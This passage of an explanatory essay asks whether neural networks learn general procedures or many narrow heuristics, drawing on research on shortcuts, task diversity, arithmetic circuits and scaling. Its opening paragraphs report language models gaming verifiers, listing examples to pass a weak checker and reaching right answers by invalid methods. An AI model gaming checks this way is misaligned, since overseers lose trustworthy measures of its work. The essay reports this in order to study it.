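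Later work has found shortcuts in more capable models. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3 on tasks that required them to infer a general rule from examples, such as what makes a plant toxic. The models sometimes listed the toxic plants instead, and a checker that looked only at those plants accepted the list. Renaming the plants exposed the shortcut, because a list, unlike a general rule, fails when the names change. In a controlled training comparison with equally difficult questions, a checker that used only the original names encouraged the shortcut, while one that also required answers to work after renaming prevented it.

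Hard questions can still have shortcuts. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), frontier models sometimes reach correct answers on advanced science benchmarks by invalid methods, and blocking those methods lowers their scores by varying amounts. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses difficulty to elicit shortcuts. Its experiments kept only challenging mathematics problems, and in one setting tied each answer to the problem's index number, so a model could earn full reward without doing the mathematics.

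### When questions are too hard for the network

Difficulty can also push a network towards a shortcut directly. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied transformers that identify which pairs of points in a graph have a path between them. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can answer correctly for every graph in which connected points are at most 3^*L* links apart, but not for every graph with longer distances. The limit is 9 links for two layers and 27 for three.

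Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 points were almost perfect at judging whether two points were connected in new graphs of the same kind. But they failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-point chains, even though connected points in those graphs are at most nine links apart. They had learned the shortcut of guessing that two points are connected if both have many links.

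The proof shows why. When a connected pair is too far apart, the correct algorithm runs out of layers before it finds the path, so strengthening it doesn't reduce the error, whereas strengthening the shortcut of counting links often does. If such pairs are common enough, training strengthens the shortcut, even though the algorithm would work on closer pairs. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that exceeded the network's limit, training suppressed the shortcut. Both simplified and standard transformers then learned the more general, exact algorithm from the easier graphs that remained.

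Harder questions can therefore weaken the procedure that training is meant to teach, whereas controlled variation weakens the shortcut. Suppose a half-learned procedure gets 90 percent of questions right and a cue gets 80 percent. Lengthening the questions might reduce the procedure's score to 60 percent and leave the cue's at 80, so training would tend to favour the cue. Rebalancing the original questions so that the cue is right only half the time would leave the procedure well ahead. Longer questions can help once the network can handle them, because methods that work only on short questions then fail. A model that writes out its steps can handle longer questions, so a question that favours a shortcut in a single forward pass might favour the real procedure in such a model.

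Controlled variation works only against cues that the designers know about or happen to disrupt, and cues are much easier to identify and disrupt in graphs than in questions about medicine or law. It also can't distinguish between two procedures that are both correct, such as merging paths in parallel and exploring them one at a time.

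## What happens when the number of training tasks is varied?

Researchers usually find it hard to tell from a network's answers whether it has learned a general procedure or many particular ones. This is easier to test with in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, a prompt might list three English words with their French translations and a fourth without one, which the model then supplies. If the tasks are simple enough, researchers can calculate what a network would answer if it had memorised its training tasks and what it would answer if it used the best method for all tasks. They can then vary the number of training tasks and see which of these the network's answers match.

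### Two ways to solve a regression problem

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this test with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. A task is a hidden list of eight coefficients. Each example has eight input numbers and one output, which is the sum of each input times its coefficient, plus random noise. A prompt contains 16 examples of one task, and a transformer predicts each output from the examples before it.

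The researchers drew *M* tasks at random before training and built every training prompt from that pool. Each prompt had new inputs and noise, so the researchers could change the number of tasks without changing the amount of data.

The memorising estimator knows all *M* lists of coefficients and works out which of them the prompt probably uses. It predicts with a weighted average of the lists, in which list *i* has a weight proportional to

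exp(−*E*ᵢ / 2σ²).

Here *E*ᵢ is list *i*'s total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. A list with a total squared error of 1 gets about 55 times as much weight as a list with a total of 3. The general estimator is ridge regression, with λ in the formula given earlier set to σ². It uses only the examples in the prompt, and it is the best possible method when any list of coefficients can come up.

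The memorising estimator has lower error on the training tasks than ridge regression. With a pool of 32 tasks, a few examples are usually enough to identify the right one, while ridge regression has to estimate eight unknown numbers from the same examples. A network that behaves like ridge regression could therefore reduce its training error by memorising. Since gradient descent only reduces training error, it should favour memorising whatever the size of the pool.

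### The task-diversity threshold

The main experiments used a "base" transformer with eight layers and 128 million training prompts. The table shows how well it did on new tasks midway between pairs of training tasks, and how its predictions changed when the researchers gave it more prompts from the same pool.

| Tasks in the pool | Prompts per task | Performance on new tasks | Effect of more prompts |
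|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 million | Same as the memorising estimator | Closer to memorising |
| 1,024 | 125,000 | Better than memorising, worse than ridge regression | Closer to memorising |
| 32,768 | About 3,900 | As good as ridge regression | Closer to ridge regression |

Performance changed gradually as the pool grew, so Raventós and colleagues used the effect of extra training, shown in the last column, to locate a threshold. Extra training improved memorisation up to a pool size between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, but worsened it in larger pools, even though the network saw each task more often. Larger batches and longer training gave the same threshold.

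To test whether a network above the threshold was still memorising, only imprecisely, the researchers blurred the memorising estimator's stored tasks by whatever amount gave the best results on new tasks. The network still did better. They also trained a smaller model for four times as long, in case networks above the threshold just needed more time to memorise, and its threshold did not change.

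Another experiment used a larger transformer and varied the number of coefficients. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 coefficients, 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. The number of training tasks needed therefore about doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. This is good evidence that diversity in training tasks leads to generality, because the networks did not need training tasks close to every task they could later solve.

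### Larger networks need more tasks

The threshold fell consistently as the researchers increased weight decay, the penalty on large weights, a thousandfold. This fits the idea that weight decay favours compact solutions, although the networks with lower thresholds also performed worse.

Making a small network larger had the opposite effect. The small model, with four layers and half the base model's width, had a threshold of about 2¹¹·⁵ (2,900) tasks, compared with about 2¹⁴·⁵ (23,000) for the base model. Adding layers to the small model or widening it raised its threshold. Widening the base model did not change its threshold, and the researchers did not vary its depth. They suggest that size matters only up to a point, which the base model had already passed.

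This counts against a simple version of the claim that scale favours generality. If both models trained on the same 8,192 tasks, further training would move the small model towards ridge regression and the base model towards memorising, because that number is above the small model's threshold and below the base model's. Limited space can force compression, as noted earlier, but extra capacity lets a model store a larger collection of specific solutions. More data doesn't help on its own either, since below the threshold more prompts from the same tasks made performance on new tasks worse.

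Scale could still favour generality if the variety of tasks grows with the network, as it may when developers train larger language models on wider collections of text. But nobody knows how many tasks such a collection contains, and Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear even how to divide text into tasks. We therefore can't use their thresholds to work out whether a given language model is above or below its own threshold.

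### Is it capacity or speed?

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found a case where the threshold is not caused by the network running out of room to memorise, which is the most obvious explanation. They created *K* random items and randomly assigned each item one of two labels. Each prompt showed 100 items with their labels, then repeated one of the items without its label. A one-layer transformer could supply the missing label by remembering it from training or by finding the matching item in the prompt. Only the second method works on new items.

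The network switched from memorising to looking up when the training set had about 10,000 items, even though the same kind of memorising component could eventually memorise sets of up to 50,000 in separate tests. Nguyen and Reddy argue that the outcome depends on which method the network learns first. In their model, the lookup circuit learns at a rate proportional to the average probability that the memorising circuit still gives to the wrong label. This probability starts at about 0.5, so if memorising has already reduced it to 0.05, the lookup circuit learns ten times more slowly. If it falls towards zero quickly enough, the lookup circuit never forms. A larger set takes longer to memorise, which gives the lookup circuit time to develop.

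The theory predicts that the threshold rises in proportion to *n*^1.43, where *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, because a longer prompt makes lookup slower to learn. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41, so doubling the length of the prompt raised the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. Near the threshold, most of about 250 runs that differed only in their random starting points either learned lookup early or never learned it, so the same training set can produce either solution by chance.

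In another experiment, every prompt had equal numbers of the two labels. In ordinary random prompts, the right answer is slightly more likely to be the more common label, and this weak cue pushes the network towards reading labels from the prompt. Without it, the threshold was much higher and many runs never learned lookup. Balancing the logic puzzles had removed a shortcut that competed with reasoning, but here the cue helped the network learn the general method. Designers who remove every cue may therefore also keep gradient descent from finding the procedure they want.

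Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out a role for capacity in other settings. Their task is also far simpler than regression, since the general method only has to find a match and copy its label.

### A trade-off between error and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the threshold without describing the circuits. The paper studies regression, classification and a task in which a network sees balls drawn from one of *M* urns and predicts the next ball. A memorising predictor works out which of the known urns the balls came from. A generalising predictor ignores the known urns and predicts from how often each type of ball has appeared so far.

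They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. After *n* steps of training, the weights depend on

log odds of memorising = γ*n*^(1−α) × (*L*_gen − *L*_mem) − ln 2 × (*K*_mem^β − *K*_gen^β).

*L* is a predictor's average error on the training tasks, and *K* is its complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the predictor's code and data. The first term is the evidence for memorising, which builds up because memorising gives lower error. The second is a penalty for the extra complexity of storing the tasks. If the two are equal, the network's output is halfway between those of the two predictors. If the evidence exceeds the penalty by 3, the memorising predictor gets 95 percent of the weight.

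The formula has only three fitted parameters. α controls how quickly the value of extra training declines, β controls how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets the overall scale of the evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to networks' predictions at some combinations of training time and number of tasks, and the formula also predicted the networks' behaviour at the other combinations. For linear regression, it explained an average of about 97 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions.

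Adding training tasks raises the memorising predictor's penalty, because it has more to store, and shrinks its advantage in error, because a dense pool of tasks resembles the full range. Suppose α is 0.5, γ times the difference in error is 0.5, and the penalty is 100. The two terms are then equal after 40,000 steps, since the square root of 40,000 is 200 and half of that is 100. If extra tasks double the penalty and halve the advantage, the terms become equal only after 640,000 steps, 16 times as long.

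The formula also reproduces the effect of network size. As the researchers widened part of the network, the best-fitting β fell and the network memorised more. Larger networks therefore seem to be less biased towards simple solutions, at least in these tasks.

The close fit supports the simplicity bias that the argument for search relies on, but Wurgaft and colleagues built that bias into the formula rather than deriving it from gradient descent. They also concede that compressed program length is a crude measure of how hard it is for a transformer to implement a predictor. The formula describes the result of a competition, which is compatible with a race between circuits. The paper on that race, which Gautam Reddy also co-wrote, describes how the competition unfolds in a particular network.

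### General solutions that do not last

In the formula, evidence for memorising keeps growing with training while the complexity penalty stays the same. At intermediate numbers of tasks, a network should therefore learn the general solution first and lose it later, which is the opposite order to grokking. Researchers call this transient generalization, and Wurgaft and colleagues saw it in all three of their settings. Raventós and colleagues had also seen networks below the threshold approach ridge regression early in training and then move away from it.

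The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that more training brought networks closer to ridge regression, even when they trained the small model for two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that this is permanent. In their urn task, networks with many training tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. On this view, the threshold is only the number of tasks above which networks take longer to return to memorising than the researchers trained them. But their formula also allows this time to approach infinity when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give almost the same answers. Neither result settles the dispute for regression, because the small model might have drifted back with more training, and the urn task might behave differently from regression.

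Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) suggest in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that there are two thresholds. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *K* Markov chains, each with ten states and fixed probabilities for moving from one state to the next. The network has to predict the next state, either by recognising a chain from training or by estimating the probabilities from the sequence.

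| Number of chains | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises, and never learns the general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns the general method, then goes back to memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps the general method |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns the general circuit and how quickly it memorises. The threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing what the network could represent, and it rose tenfold when they sped up memorising by telling part of the network which chain it was seeing. These interventions are stronger evidence for a race between the two than a good fit would be, because they changed the speeds directly.

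The upper threshold probably depends on capacity, but the evidence for it is less direct, because no experiment can show that a network will never go back to memorising. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the general method lasted and found that the time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − *K*)², where *K* is the number of chains. This puts the threshold at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, from the share of chains that networks memorised, put it nearer 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves stored chains cut the threshold by a factor of ten. A larger network may therefore need many more tasks before it keeps a general solution for good.

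These results complicate the toy model of search and tuning described earlier, in which extra training on the same tasks left the amount of search unchanged. In these networks, extra training can replace a general method with a specific one, so both the number of different tasks and how often training repeats them matter.

### Many tasks can still be too similar

A pool can contain a huge number of tasks that are all much alike. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this using regression tasks with ten coefficients each. They treated each list of coefficients as a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks all came from a cap around one pole, and the angle from the pole to the edge of the cap set how varied they were. An angle of 180 degrees covers the whole sphere. Every prompt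 used a newly drawn task, so the network never had a fixed list of tasks to memorise.

Networks trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks near the opposite pole, which are at least 55 degrees from any task in a 120-degree cap. With noise in the examples, this change happened at about 135 degrees. It stayed near 120 degrees when the networks had two, three or ten layers, and when the researchers varied the number of coefficients.

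The region left out of training is smaller than the angle suggests. A 120-degree cap covers 75 percent of an ordinary sphere, but about 94 percent of a ten-dimensional one. The networks extended their method to tasks quite unlike any in training, but only after training had covered most of the possible directions.

The researchers then trained 480 networks, varying the cap's angle and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, networks failed on new ones even inside the cap. With many tasks in a narrow cap, they succeeded inside it and failed outside. Networks succeeded everywhere only when they had trained on enough tasks with enough spread. A large number of training tasks therefore doesn't by itself guarantee enough variety.

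With short prompts, networks that had specialised in a small cap predicted better within it than ordinary least squares, a standard general method for regression. They could use what they had learned about likely tasks to make up for having few examples. If a model is mostly given familiar kinds of question, using a general method may make it less accurate on them.

Generalizing along one dimension also doesn't guarantee generalizing along others. Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution, when the relationship between inputs and outputs changed, or when the new tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. They suspect that more varied training inputs would have helped with the change in input distribution.

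### Estimators that generalise without planning

These experiments support the claim that training on diverse tasks leads to general solutions, but the general solutions were estimators such as ridge regression, which generalises without searching. Raventós and colleagues showed that their networks' predictions match ridge regression, but did not study how the networks compute them. They mention a hypothesis that transformers do regression by running a form of gradient descent across their layers, which they say needs more testing on trained networks. If it is right, such a network improves a candidate answer step by step, which is closer to search.

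Gibson and colleagues did look inside their networks. In the general circuit, the first layer labels each state with the state that preceded it. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. If state 4 has appeared ten times and state 7 followed it six times, the circuit gives state 7 a probability of about 60 percent. This works for chains the network has never seen, but it involves no plans to score or goal to reach.

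Only the memorising circuit had a part that the researchers could swap. It condenses the sequence into a "task vector" that identifies the chain, and a later layer uses the vector to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities. When they replaced the vector from one chain with the vector from another, the network predicted as if the sequence came from the second chain. The vector selects a stored set of probabilities and does not specify an outcome to bring about, so the swap is only a little like retargeting.

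In all these experiments, a new prompt changes the data but not the goal, which is always to predict the next value accurately. Testing for a retargetable search would require giving a trained network a different goal without retraining it. For example, a regression network could be asked to choose the inputs that produce the largest output, or to find coefficients that minimise the largest error instead of the average squared error. None of the experiments tried this. Each network also learned only one family of tasks, so the results can't show whether a network trained on several families would use the same procedure for all of them.

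## Do networks keep adding narrow rules as they grow?

The experiments that varied the number of tasks used small transformers, each trained on one family of problems. Language models are much larger and learn from far more varied text. If growth mainly adds heuristics, a bigger model should contain more narrow rules, whereas if it favours general procedures, more of the model's tasks should rely on the same parts. Researchers have looked inside trained networks to find out which happens.

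### Arithmetic without a general method

Arithmetic is a useful test because a short procedure, the column method taught in school, works for every sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models do arithmetic: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra arithmetic training.

Their running example is "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. To find the parts of the model that matter, they ran it on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38, and recorded the activity of every part. They then reran "226 − 68 =" with one part's activity replaced by the recording. A part mattered if this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, carry the numbers and the operator to the final position. From about halfway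 through the network, the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one position at a time) produce the answer there.

Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number. The larger that number is, the more strongly the neuron raises or lowers the scores of certain outputs. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get the arithmetic right. Most of them respond to simple numerical patterns. One neuron fires on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others fire when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range.

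None of these rules can do the subtraction alone, but together they can. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, a second favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three. The real rules are less tidy, and each raises the right answer's score only slightly.

An automated test classed 91 percent of the important neurons as heuristics of some recognisable type. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that fitted the heuristic fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other sums. The drop was partial because several unrelated heuristics support each answer.

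Combining heuristics lets Llama3-8B do many additions with relatively few neurons. The model has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, which allows about half a million different additions with answers in that range. It handles them with about 3,200 important neurons, though it makes some mistakes. The additions it got wrong matched more heuristics, on average, than the ones it got right, so the mistakes don't come from a shortage of rules. But the heuristics that matched the wrong additions gave the right answer a weaker total push. Better rules might therefore help more than additional ones.

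The researchers also looked at earlier versions of Pythia-6.9B, starting from step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest at which it was good at arithmetic. The model built up its final set of heuristics gradually. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. There was therefore no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced, or of a late switch to a general method, as in grokking.

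Llama3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama3-8B, but it also relies on heuristics rather than the column method. However, these models may have had little chance to learn that method, because they receive a number like 226 as a single token instead of separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. They also chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people recognise, so they could have missed a less familiar method.

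### Rules for particular squares in Othello

Nikankin and colleagues point to similar findings in Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. It was trained on random games of Othello, in which players flip a line of the opponent's pieces by trapping it between two of their own. The network only had to predict legal moves, but its internal activity came to record which player owns each square.

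Researchers who examined the network in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the board with many independent rules. For example, if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning held by the opponent of the player whose turn it now is. An earlier neuron blocks this rule when B4 is empty. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the estimate.

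Other neurons detect arrangements of pieces that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in three of the network's layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers usually made little difference, lowering the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percentage points on average.

The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm. They noted that the network seems much too large for Othello, so it has room to store many rules. A smaller network, they added, might have to learn something more general. This fits the regression experiments, where larger networks needed more training tasks before they learned a general method.

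One reader questioned whether a tidier algorithm would fit in a transformer. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move, because which pieces flip depends on earlier flips. In a transformer, the finished board for move 20 exists only in the later layers, so the earlier layers can't use it to work out the board for move 21. A single rule for every square would also have to run many times within one forward pass, which is the problem Vendrov raised about recursive search.

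A later investigation, *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, tested a theory of how the MLP blocks compute which pieces flip, and found it to be wrong. It describes this as possible "mild evidence against" the idea that single neurons apply rules a person can interpret, but it tested only a very specific set of rules. The network might still use heuristics spread across many neurons, so this result is little evidence that it uses a compact algorithm.

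### The quantization model

Arithmetic and Othello are single tasks, but *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an account of what a network gains across all its tasks as it grows. The account is meant to explain why error falls smoothly and predictably as networks grow, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly.

In this model, networks learn separate units of knowledge or skill called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The model also assumes that the frequencies follow a power law. The *k*-th most useful quantum matters for a fraction of predictions proportional to

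*k*^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number that controls how quickly usefulness declines. If every quantum reduces error by the same amount on the predictions that need it, a network with the first *n* quanta makes avoidable errors only where it needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later quanta gives

reducible loss ∝ *n*^−α.

Reducible loss is the part of the error that further learning could remove. To halve it, a network needs 2^(1/α) times as many quanta, which is an enormous increase when α is small.

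| α | Example | Increase in quanta needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | An artificial data set | About 6 times |
| 0.1 | A round number for illustration | About 1,000 times |
| 0.083 | Pythia language models | About 4,200 times |

With α at 0.1, cutting the loss to a quarter takes about a million times as many quanta. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times the parameters has room for ten times the quanta. On this account, a growing network mostly adds ever rarer skills.

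The artificial data set had 500 subtasks. In each one, the network received a string of 100 bits and had to compute whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd. Extra input bits identified the subtask, and some subtasks were much more common than others. The networks usually learned each subtask suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency. Larger networks learned more subtasks. The average error across subtasks fell along a smooth curve.

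The evidence from language models was weaker. The exponent of 0.083 comes from six Pythia models, and the researchers left out a seventh, larger one because it did not fit the trend. Error on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes rather than at just one, so most predictions would have to depend on several quanta.

To look for the quanta themselves, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. They grouped tokens that would change the model's weights in similar ways during training, assuming that similar changes indicate a shared mechanism. Some groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, whereas the theory predicts −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the measurement is compatible with the theory but is not a precise test of it.

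The model assumes that everything a network learns comes in discrete units, that the units are independent, and that larger networks add to what smaller ones know. Michaud and colleagues say the first assumption is probably their riskiest. They also accept that making a network larger might completely change what it learns.

Even if the model is correct, its quanta need not be narrow rules. The definition covers both a module that retrieves one fact and one that "implements an algorithm". A general search that helped with 5 percent of all predictions would count as a single quantum. Because it would be used so often, the network could learn it early and then add rare facts and rules as it grew. The loss would still follow the same curve, so a smooth curve is compatible with both a bag of heuristics and a unified search that draws on a growing stock of knowledge.

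### When skills build on one another

Later work drops the assumption that frequency alone determines the order of learning. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the roughly ten times expected if only frequency mattered, because it began to improve rapidly once the network had learned the common one. The researchers explain this as competition between the tasks, in which the common one determines most of the changes to the weights while its errors are still large.

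This kind of learning in stages can also make skills look more separate than they are. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) studied the same type of artificial task and found that a model with fully independent skills predicted the behaviour of real networks, even though the skills in those networks are not independent. This is probably because networks learn common skills much faster than rare ones, so the skills have little chance to interfere with each other. A good fit to such a model is therefore weak evidence that a network stores skills separately.

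Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, let some skills depend on others. In their theory, the priority of a skill *q* is

*p*_q / κ_q.

Here *p*_q is the fraction of examples that need the skill, and κ_q is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network already knows. Suppose a search would help with 10 percent of examples but is 1,000 times as hard to learn as a simple rule that helps with 0.1 percent. The rule then has ten times the search's priority. But if the network first learns the parts of the search for other reasons, the search might become only 50 times as hard to learn as the rule, and would then have twice the rule's priority.

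The researchers tested whether the training data affects this order. They built pairs of tasks in which the answer to the "child" task depended on the answer to the "parent" task, so a network could learn the parent first and reuse it, or learn the child directly. When questions about the child were only 1.1 times as common as questions about the parent, networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, networks learned most of the children first, even though the tasks were the same. The researchers interpret this as a shortcut. A training set with many hard composite questions and few simple ones could therefore lead to more separate solutions and less reuse.

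In a similar experiment, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (*On the creation of narrow AI*, 2025) found that a network sometimes can't learn a narrow skill without broad training. They trained networks on strings of 64 bits. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s among four particular bits was odd. In a hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those bits together. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples. None of 40 networks trained on only the hard task learned it within two billion.

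The number of possibilities helps explain the difference. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has solved the easy tasks can combine their four answers and never has to find all 16 bits at once. Networks with two hidden layers, which can use the second to combine the answers, learned the hard task much faster than networks with one. But the easy tasks also helped the networks with one hidden layer, so this kind of reuse can't be the whole explanation.

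This supports the earlier suggestion that easy questions can help a network learn hard ones that need the same parts. But the researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that developers can train many narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, on narrow data alone.

They also trained networks on two separate families of tasks and then tried to delete the second. They removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover the first family with a little more training. That training often brought back part of the second family too, though this varied a lot with the networks' random starting points. Skills with no logical connection can therefore end up in the same neurons, so shared neurons are not enough to show that two tasks use the same procedure.

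Variety in the data also affects how much a larger network benefits from its size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on small collections of text. A shortage of distinct text hurt larger models more. A formula in which model size and data interact predicted the losses better than several alternatives, including one based on quanta. The original quantization model treats size and data as separate limits on the number of quanta. The new formula drops that separation but still treats learning as the acquisition of skills.

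### Shared features in a larger language model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has looked directly for shared parts. In 2025 its researchers introduced the *Circuit Tracing* method. They train a substitute for a model's MLP blocks that is easier to interpret because it breaks the model's activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They then trace how the features influence one another as the model answers a particular question.

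The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some features represent the idea of an opposite and others represent smallness, and most of these are active in all three languages. Separate features identify the language and help to produce the right word in it. To check this, the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English question, and the model then gave a synonym in each of the three languages. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the output language, without changing the rest of the computation. The replacement features worked only at several times their normal strength, so the interventions do not exactly reproduce the model's normal computation.

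Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. To measure this overlap, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics, then divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. If 100 features are active on the English version and 100 on the French, and 50 of these are the same, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or a third. Overlap was highest in the middle layers.

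This is the most direct evidence here that growth increases sharing, but it comes from only two models. The measure also depends on how the method divides a model's activity into features. If the method splits "small" into one feature for English and another for French, the measured overlap falls even if the model treats both words the same way.

The same study found heuristics for arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku follows two paths at once. An approximate path estimates that the sum is near 92. A more exact path uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as in the column method.

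The rule that 6 plus 9 ends in 5 is very narrow, but the model uses it in varied contexts. The feature for this rule was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal's volume numbers count years from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that represents 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

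A rule that computes something narrow can therefore still apply in many contexts. Before the model can use the rule on a citation, another part of the model has to detect that the citation requires addition and identify which numbers to add. The researchers have not explained how the model does this. It might use a separate trigger for each context or one of the selectors discussed earlier, not all of which count as search.

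### How much do circuits overlap?

In 2026 studies of language models, the answer depends on the size of the parts being compared. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the circuits behind six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They first treated each attention head and MLP block as one part, then looked at individual neurons.

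| | Whole heads and blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks use the same parts | Mostly | Only when the tasks are closely related |
| Switching off a task's own circuit does more damage than switching off another task's | Hardly (0.7 or 5.4 points more, depending on the method) | Much more |
| Examples of the same task use the same parts | Mostly | Rarely |

Both columns can be true of the same network. If addition uses 200 neurons in a block and logic uses a different 200, the two tasks use the same block but share no neurons. Closely related tasks can also share neurons. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, about 45 percent of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to it, so more than half also mattered for at least one other operation.

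The low agreement between examples of the same task fits a bag of heuristics, in which different sums trigger different rules, but the measurement method may explain part of it. Li and Subramani found circuits with two standard methods. For whole heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Estimates of sharing are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different methods.

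The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training. The parts of the model that mattered for different examples of the same task overlapped most within the first 32 billion tokens, and the overlap then declined. This could mean that the model was adding more specialised rules as it learned, but the researchers measured only which parts mattered, not what they did.

Two other studies compare circuits across models. *What, Where, and How* (2026) examined models that write code. Ranking programming languages by how much of their circuits they shared gave the same order across models, but the amount of sharing differed, so it depends partly on the model and not just on how similar the languages are. The paper also points out that features extracted separately from two models have no built-in correspondence, so researchers can't simply count how many features a larger model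 shares with a smaller one.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for wrap-around arithmetic, the kind of task used to study grokking, were 52 to 82 percent similar in structure across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. Tasks with clean mathematical definitions had more compact circuits than tasks in ordinary language. This suggests that different models can learn similar solutions to the same task, but not that one model uses the same solution for many tasks.

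None of these three studies counts both the narrow rules and the shared parts in a single family of models as it grows. Anthropic's comparison across languages comes closest, but it measures only sharing.

### Can both kinds of growth happen at once?

Larger networks can have both more narrow rules and more machinery shared across tasks. Suppose a small model has 1,000 skills, of which 100 serve many tasks, and a larger one has 10,000, of which 2,000 serve many tasks. The number of narrow skills rises from 900 to 8,000, while the shared fraction doubles from 10 to 20 percent. A researcher could correctly describe the larger model as a bigger bag of heuristics, based on the number of rules, and as more general, based on their overlap.

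Shared parts and rare skills may even support each other. The experiments with easy and hard tasks suggest that shared parts make rare skills easier to learn, and each new skill that uses a shared part increases the benefit of improving that part. In the quantization model, most further progress comes from skills that are individually rare, so a network with excellent shared parts would still gain from learning more facts and special cases.

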